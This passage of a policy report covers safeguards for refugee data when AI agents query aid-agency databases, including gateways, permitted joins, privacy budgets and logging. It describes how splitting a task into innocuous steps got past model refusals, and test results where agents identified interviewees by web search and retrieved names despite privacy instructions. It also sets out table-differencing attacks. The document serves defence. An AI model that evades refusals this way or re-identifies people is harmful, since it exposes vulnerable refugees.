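Whether it is acceptable to frustrate 33 aid workers depends on what the nine hostile users do next. The refusals may save lives if most of them give up, but make nobody safer if all nine download another model. No published study has followed users after a refusal to find out which is more common.

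## Which permissions should surround the model

If a model refuses a request, the user can open a new conversation and ask for the same thing in smaller pieces. Wen and Li tested a version of this on the 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published. They split the task of identifying a speaker into three steps, ending with a web search for public works that fitted the speaker's description. No step mentioned identifying anyone, which avoided refusals. A model with access to only one conversation has no information about what happened in the others. It also cannot check who is typing, and it may work out who someone is without stating the name.

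Access control sets rules on who may query which data, for what purpose and in what detail. The software that enforces these rules, often called a gateway, sits between the model and an agency's databases. It can check a login, keep a record of past queries and withhold a file however persuasive the request is. But it protects only the data behind it, not tables that anyone can download.

### One question, eight controls

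Ana Reval, a nutritionist in Dorra, wants to know whether children whose families missed the last food distribution have also missed their measles vaccination. If so, she wants a nurse to visit them. She types this into an assistant connected to her agency's databases.

Reval's work account identifies her to the gateway as a member of the nutrition staff whose role covers only Dorra. She picks "vaccination planning" from a list of purposes. That choice opens the ration records and the clinic's vaccination list but not the protection case notes. The gateway may join those two files by registration number, but it may not join either to the needs survey, because the interviewers told people that their answers would carry no names.

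The gateway calculates the rates and gives the assistant one line per block, leaving out any group of fewer than ten families. It also checks that nobody could combine the new table with earlier answers to single out a family. When Reval asks which families to visit, the clinic's head nurse sees Reval's reason and the number of families, and approves the request. The names go to the visiting nurse and never appear in the chat. A log keeps the questions, the approval and the records the software read.

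| Control | Misuse it could stop | Legitimate work it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Verified role | A stranger uses a leaked link | Reval covers for a sick colleague in another camp |
| Declared purpose | Staff reuse vaccination data to choose families for return | Cholera breaks out and nobody has defined a purpose for it |
| Permitted datasets | An agent reads a girl's protection file while looking for her vaccination record | A nurse wants to know whether the girl is afraid to visit the clinic |
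| Permitted joins | An agent puts names to survey respondents | A doctor wants to find a respondent who reported a very sick child |
| Smallest reportable group | Someone locates four families from one hamlet | Reval needs to see that none of the four has been vaccinated |
| Check against earlier answers | Someone subtracts one table from another | A colleague's earlier question makes Reval's table too risky to release |
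| Human approval for names | An agent lists 2,000 addresses overnight | A child needs a visit on a day when the head nurse is away |
| Log | A clerk sells addresses, and investigators can trace the sale | Staff avoid necessary questions that might look suspicious |

The purpose a user picks from the list limits the data they can get afterward. The choice is weak evidence of their intent, because they can lie, but someone who falsely claims to be planning vaccinations gets only vaccination data and has to lie again to get anything else.

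Some of these controls already exist. In August 2026, ActivityInfo, a database service that aid organisations use to manage their programmes, began letting all its customers connect assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI applications to outside data (ActivityInfo, 2026). According to ActivityInfo's *Understanding permissions for AI assistants*, this access is off until someone turns it on for a database. The assistant can then see exactly what the user who connected it can see, and that user's role can be limited to a single province or hide a single field.

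This inheritance prevents an assistant from exceeding its user's access, but it may still give the assistant too much. Reval might need access to any of Dorra's 11,300 records but would open perhaps thirty in a day. An agent with her role could read all of them within minutes. ActivityInfo warns that a read-only role is not safe for this reason. An agent should therefore have a narrower role than its user, or a daily limit on how many named records it can read.

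Narrow roles can also cause mistakes. ActivityInfo notes that two colleagues may get different totals for the same question because their roles cover different provinces, and that nothing in the answers shows this. If Reval's role covered half of Dorra, she might mistake that half's vaccination rate for the whole camp's. The gateway should label every figure with the area it covers.

Rules on joins are harder to enforce. ActivityInfo promotes combining its data with other tools, for example to compare a grant proposal stored elsewhere with a programme's results. This is useful and mostly harmless, but once an assistant has read two files, it can match their rows inside the conversation, where neither database's permission checks apply. The gateway therefore has to do the join itself and pass only the result to the assistant. ActivityInfo's "pivot analysis" tool is suitable because it runs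 on ActivityInfo's own server and returns only aggregate figures. ActivityInfo recommends it for totals from large forms, mainly to keep the data from filling up the conversation, but an agency concerned about privacy would want to make it compulsory.

MCP, the connecting standard, doesn't solve this problem either. IntuitionLabs' *MCP · Model Context Protocol* reports that authorisation is still optional in the specification, and quotes the US National Security Agency as saying that MCP lacks support for exchanging role-based permissions when a connection starts. Each database therefore has to enforce its own rules. Organisations can also have people control joins. At the ICRC, data protection staff approve the creation or alteration of a database, and an agency could require the same approval for any lasting join by treating it as a new database.

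Human approval works only if people still read the requests. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* describes how tempting it is to tick the box that always allows access. If the head nurse had to approve every table, she would probably stop reading the requests within a week. Asking her only about named results keeps requests few enough for her to think about each one.

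### Why a minimum group size fails

Hiding groups of fewer than ten does not help when two large answers differ by a single household, as the tables for Block C did. Agents make this worse because they can ask hundreds of questions, and the revealing combination may involve more than two answers. Suppose an agent asks about Block F, which has 160 households:

- 60 households come from Tesk;
- 25 include someone who cannot walk;
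- 84 come from Tesk, include someone who cannot walk, or both.

The first two answers add up to 85, so exactly one household belongs to both groups. Every answer is well above ten, and any two differ by at least ten.

One remedy is for the gateway to record which households are behind each answer and refuse a new question if its answer, combined with earlier ones, would isolate a small group. Checking answers only in pairs would miss the example above, so this audit has to consider larger combinations too. Thirty earlier answers form 435 pairs but over a billion combinations of all sizes, although algebra can quickly rule out most of these. The audit also has to consider all users' answers together, because two colleagues can compare theirs.

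A refusal can itself reveal that a group is small. If the gateway answers questions about two groups in Block F but refuses a third about households in both, the user can guess that only a few households belong to both. To prevent this, the gateway must base its decision on the wording of the question without looking at the count, so it will refuse many harmless questions.

With fixed tables, the agency chooses in advance which figures an agent may look up and checks them against each other before release. The World Bank's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination* describes a tool of this kind for economic statistics. If a user asks for Nigeria's growth rate in 2020, the assistant requests that indicator and receives the published value. An agent cannot learn more than the tables contain, however many questions it asks. But Reval's question would have no answer until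 someone built a table of vaccinations by missed distribution and checked it against the others.

A cumulative privacy budget allows new questions but limits what all the answers together can reveal. The gateway adds random noise to each answer, as in differential privacy, and stops answering once the answers' epsilons, which limit how much each can reveal, add up to a set total. With a total of 1, someone who began 50% sure that a household belonged to a group could end up at most 73% sure, whatever they asked. Ten overlapping counts could each use 0.1, giving each a standard error of about 14 households. If an agent asked 100 questions, each could use only 0.01, and the error would be about 141 households, too large for a count within a block of 160 to be useful. More refined accounting would reduce the error somewhat. An agent exploring a file could use up the budget in an afternoon, whereas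 a person might ask only five questions.

For most aid agencies, fixed tables seem the best default because planners ask much the same questions every month. Tables also use the privacy budget efficiently, since a count for every block uses no more epsilon than a count for one, provided each household lives in only one block. None of the three remedies can take account of a table that another organisation publishes later.

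### Logging what an agent reads

A log of an agent's answers would miss names the agent retrieved but withheld. Even with privacy instructions, the person's name appeared in the retrieved material in 43.8% of runs, so Wen and Li argue that an audit must cover both what an agent retrieves and what it says. For an aid agency, that means logging every record the agent opens and every search it sends to an outside service.

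ActivityInfo records each change an assistant makes under the name of the user who connected it. This would help an agency find out who altered a ration list. But an assistant can search for people without changing any data, so the agency also needs a record of what the assistant read.

Any outgoing search that contains a personal name the user did not supply should raise an alarm, and a gateway could hold it before it is sent. In the AgentDoxx tests, once a model had searched for the right person by name, it went on to identify that person over 99% of the time. The share of correct identifications this alarm would catch depends on the model's reasoning effort. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Terra searched for the person by name in 33.9% of interviews and identified 48.1% of the interviewees, so the alarm would have caught about 70% of its correct identifications. With reasoning switched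 off, it searched by name in 6.0% of interviews and identified 38.9% of the interviewees, so the alarm would have caught only about 15%.

It would be simpler to turn off web search whenever an agent works with refugees' records. Reval does not need the web to compare a ration list with a vaccination list. A tracing officer might need it if a missing parent has posted an appeal online, and could ask for an exception.

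### What is in use and what is only planned

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *HDX Terms of Service* let anyone download public files from the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX) without an account, so HDX needs no permission system for them. Volunteers and companies have built connectors that let AI assistants query the site, including PyPI's *Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX) MCP Server* and one listed in Claude Marketplaces' *Hdx*. Users can run the second connector alongside more than 250 other data sources, which makes datasets easier to combine.

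HDX restricts automated traffic with firewalls and limits on the rate of requests. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* (2026) describes how staff used these measures in 2025, when surges in demand reached 20 to 30 times the normal level. The measures keep the site running but do not protect the people in the data, since a patient visitor can still download everything. The Centre also wants its figures to appear in chatbots' answers, which makes sense for data that is safe to publish.

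The important decision on HDX therefore comes before publication. Language models on UN servers now scan files for sensitive content, in addition to staff review. When a contributor releases a file on request, it sends the copy outside HDX, so HDX cannot limit what the recipient's AI agent does with it.

UNHCR's internal assistant, SHAPE, searches databases, guidance and country documents. UNHCR (2026) says it must ensure that AI access to its systems does not leak people's ethnicity, religion or legal status, but it does not explain which records SHAPE can reach or how staff roles limit its access. These details would be the most useful thing for UNHCR to publish next.

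| | In use | Planned or under development |
|---|---|---|
| ActivityInfo | Role limits, AI access off by default, record of changes | AI tools built into the platform |
| HDX | Screening before publication, release on request | – |
| UNHCR | Technical review board, register of applications, test environments | A body to coordinate AI oversight, a fuller governance framework |
| WFP | A test environment, internal AI guidance | A framework for AI governance and risk |

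The entries for UNHCR and WFP come from documents written in or around 2025, so either agency's policies may have changed since. UNHCR (2025) requires an impact assessment when staff start planning an AI system. WFP writes in its AI strategy that its governance framework "will need to be developed". In a later document, WFP cites interim guidance from 2025 but marks it as internal only, so refugees and outside experts cannot check what it allows.

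Many aid workers have no such rules. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,729 people in January 2026. About 30% were using AI agents, but only 23% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The share with a policy was 39% in UN agencies and 13% in local organisations. Respondents chose to take part, so the true shares could differ.

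Even good permissions can't protect data that staff copy out of the system. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) describes a child protection worker in Australia who entered names and case details into ChatGPT to draft a court report. Investigators found that the worker might have used ChatGPT in up to 100 cases over a year. If an agency forbids this without offering an approved assistant, staff will probably do it more often.

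Secure research environments are a stricter option. Statistical offices, including Britain's, let approved researchers analyse detailed records on the office's own computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. This would suit a university studying malnutrition in Dorra, but Reval cannot wait days for someone to check her table. Wen and Li have withheld the interviews from their own test and plan a similar hosted service to give other researchers controlled access to them.

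Model developers check some customers too, as Anthropic does before adjusting its safeguards for users in cybersecurity. Such a check can show that an aid agency exists and owns the account, but not why one of the agency's 3,000 employees wants an address.

### Where permissions stop working

A complete log creates another record of the people it is meant to protect. Reval's log would show which families a nurse visited, and a tracing service's would show who is looking for whom. The log should therefore use record numbers instead of names, and the key that matches them should be stored in another country. Deleting the log early would also reduce the danger, but investigators may need it months later. Nhando reports that the intruders who reached the Red Cross's data in 2022 went undetected for over two months, so a log kept for thirty days would no longer have covered the first weeks of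 the intrusion.

The AI provider may hold a second copy of the data. ActivityInfo's *Using AI assistants with sensitive data* advises organisations to treat everything an assistant reads as disclosed to the company that runs it. Providers commonly keep conversations for a time to look for abuse, and their staff may read flagged conversations. ActivityInfo recommends keeping the most sensitive records, such as protection cases, in a separate database with AI access switched off.

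Soldiers who cannot get past a gateway can threaten the person who administers it. An agency could require a second administrator, outside the country, to approve any change of role. It could also limit each account to 100 named records a day, so that copying all 11,300 of Dorra's records would take 113 days. Distribution staff handle over 2,000 households a month, but they could check each person who comes to them without being able to search the whole list. Neither rule protects the administrator, who may be in more danger if the soldiers don't believe that someone else has to approve the change.

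These eight controls don't restrain a government that runs the system itself. If UNHCR handed Dorra's register to Sarn, Sarn's interior ministry would define the roles and purposes and keep the log. An officer searching for people on Veldia's list could then pass every control. UNHCR has the most influence before the handover, when it can still withhold home villages or refuse to transfer the register. Afterwards, only Sarn's courts or foreign pressure could limit the searches, and Sarn may have neither independent courts nor much reason to yield to the pressure.

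### Who should be responsible

Aid agencies should decide on roles, joins and approvals, because they know what the data mean and who might want them. HDX's terms already make contributors responsible for what they share. But agencies depend on governments for access, and may loosen a rule to keep a programme running. Very small agencies, such as a charity with two employees, can't staff a gateway. Larger agencies could run one for their local partners, though the partners would then depend on them for access to their own data.

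AI developers should give customers a full record of what an agent retrieved, and agree not to train on refugees' data. Developers should also watch for misuse, but the more closely they watch, the more refugee data their staff see. A sensible compromise would be to let a vetted agency do the monitoring itself and report serious incidents to the developer. Agencies also can't know who else a supplier will later work for. Nhando points out that the International Rescue Committee was working with OpenAI on tools for children in 2024, before the company had a US$200 million contract with the US Defense Department.

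Cloud providers should let the agency hold the encryption keys and should record every time their own engineers gain access. It would be unwise to ask providers to judge queries too, because they would have to read the data. An agency that holds its own keys also takes on a risk, since an office that loses them in an evacuation may lose access to the register. If the AI runs on the provider's computers, it usually has to work on decrypted records there, so the keys protect stored data better than data in use.

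Donors can pay for all this, and Nhando argues that they should make AI governance a condition of grants and cover its cost. But many donors are governments with immigration police, and their demands for proof are part of the reason the registers are so detailed. A strict condition would also hit local organisations hardest, since so few have a policy. Donors could start by funding a gateway that many small organisations share, run by a body with no power to deport anyone. The gateway would still attract intruders, so it should hold the rules and the logs but leave each organisation's records where they are.
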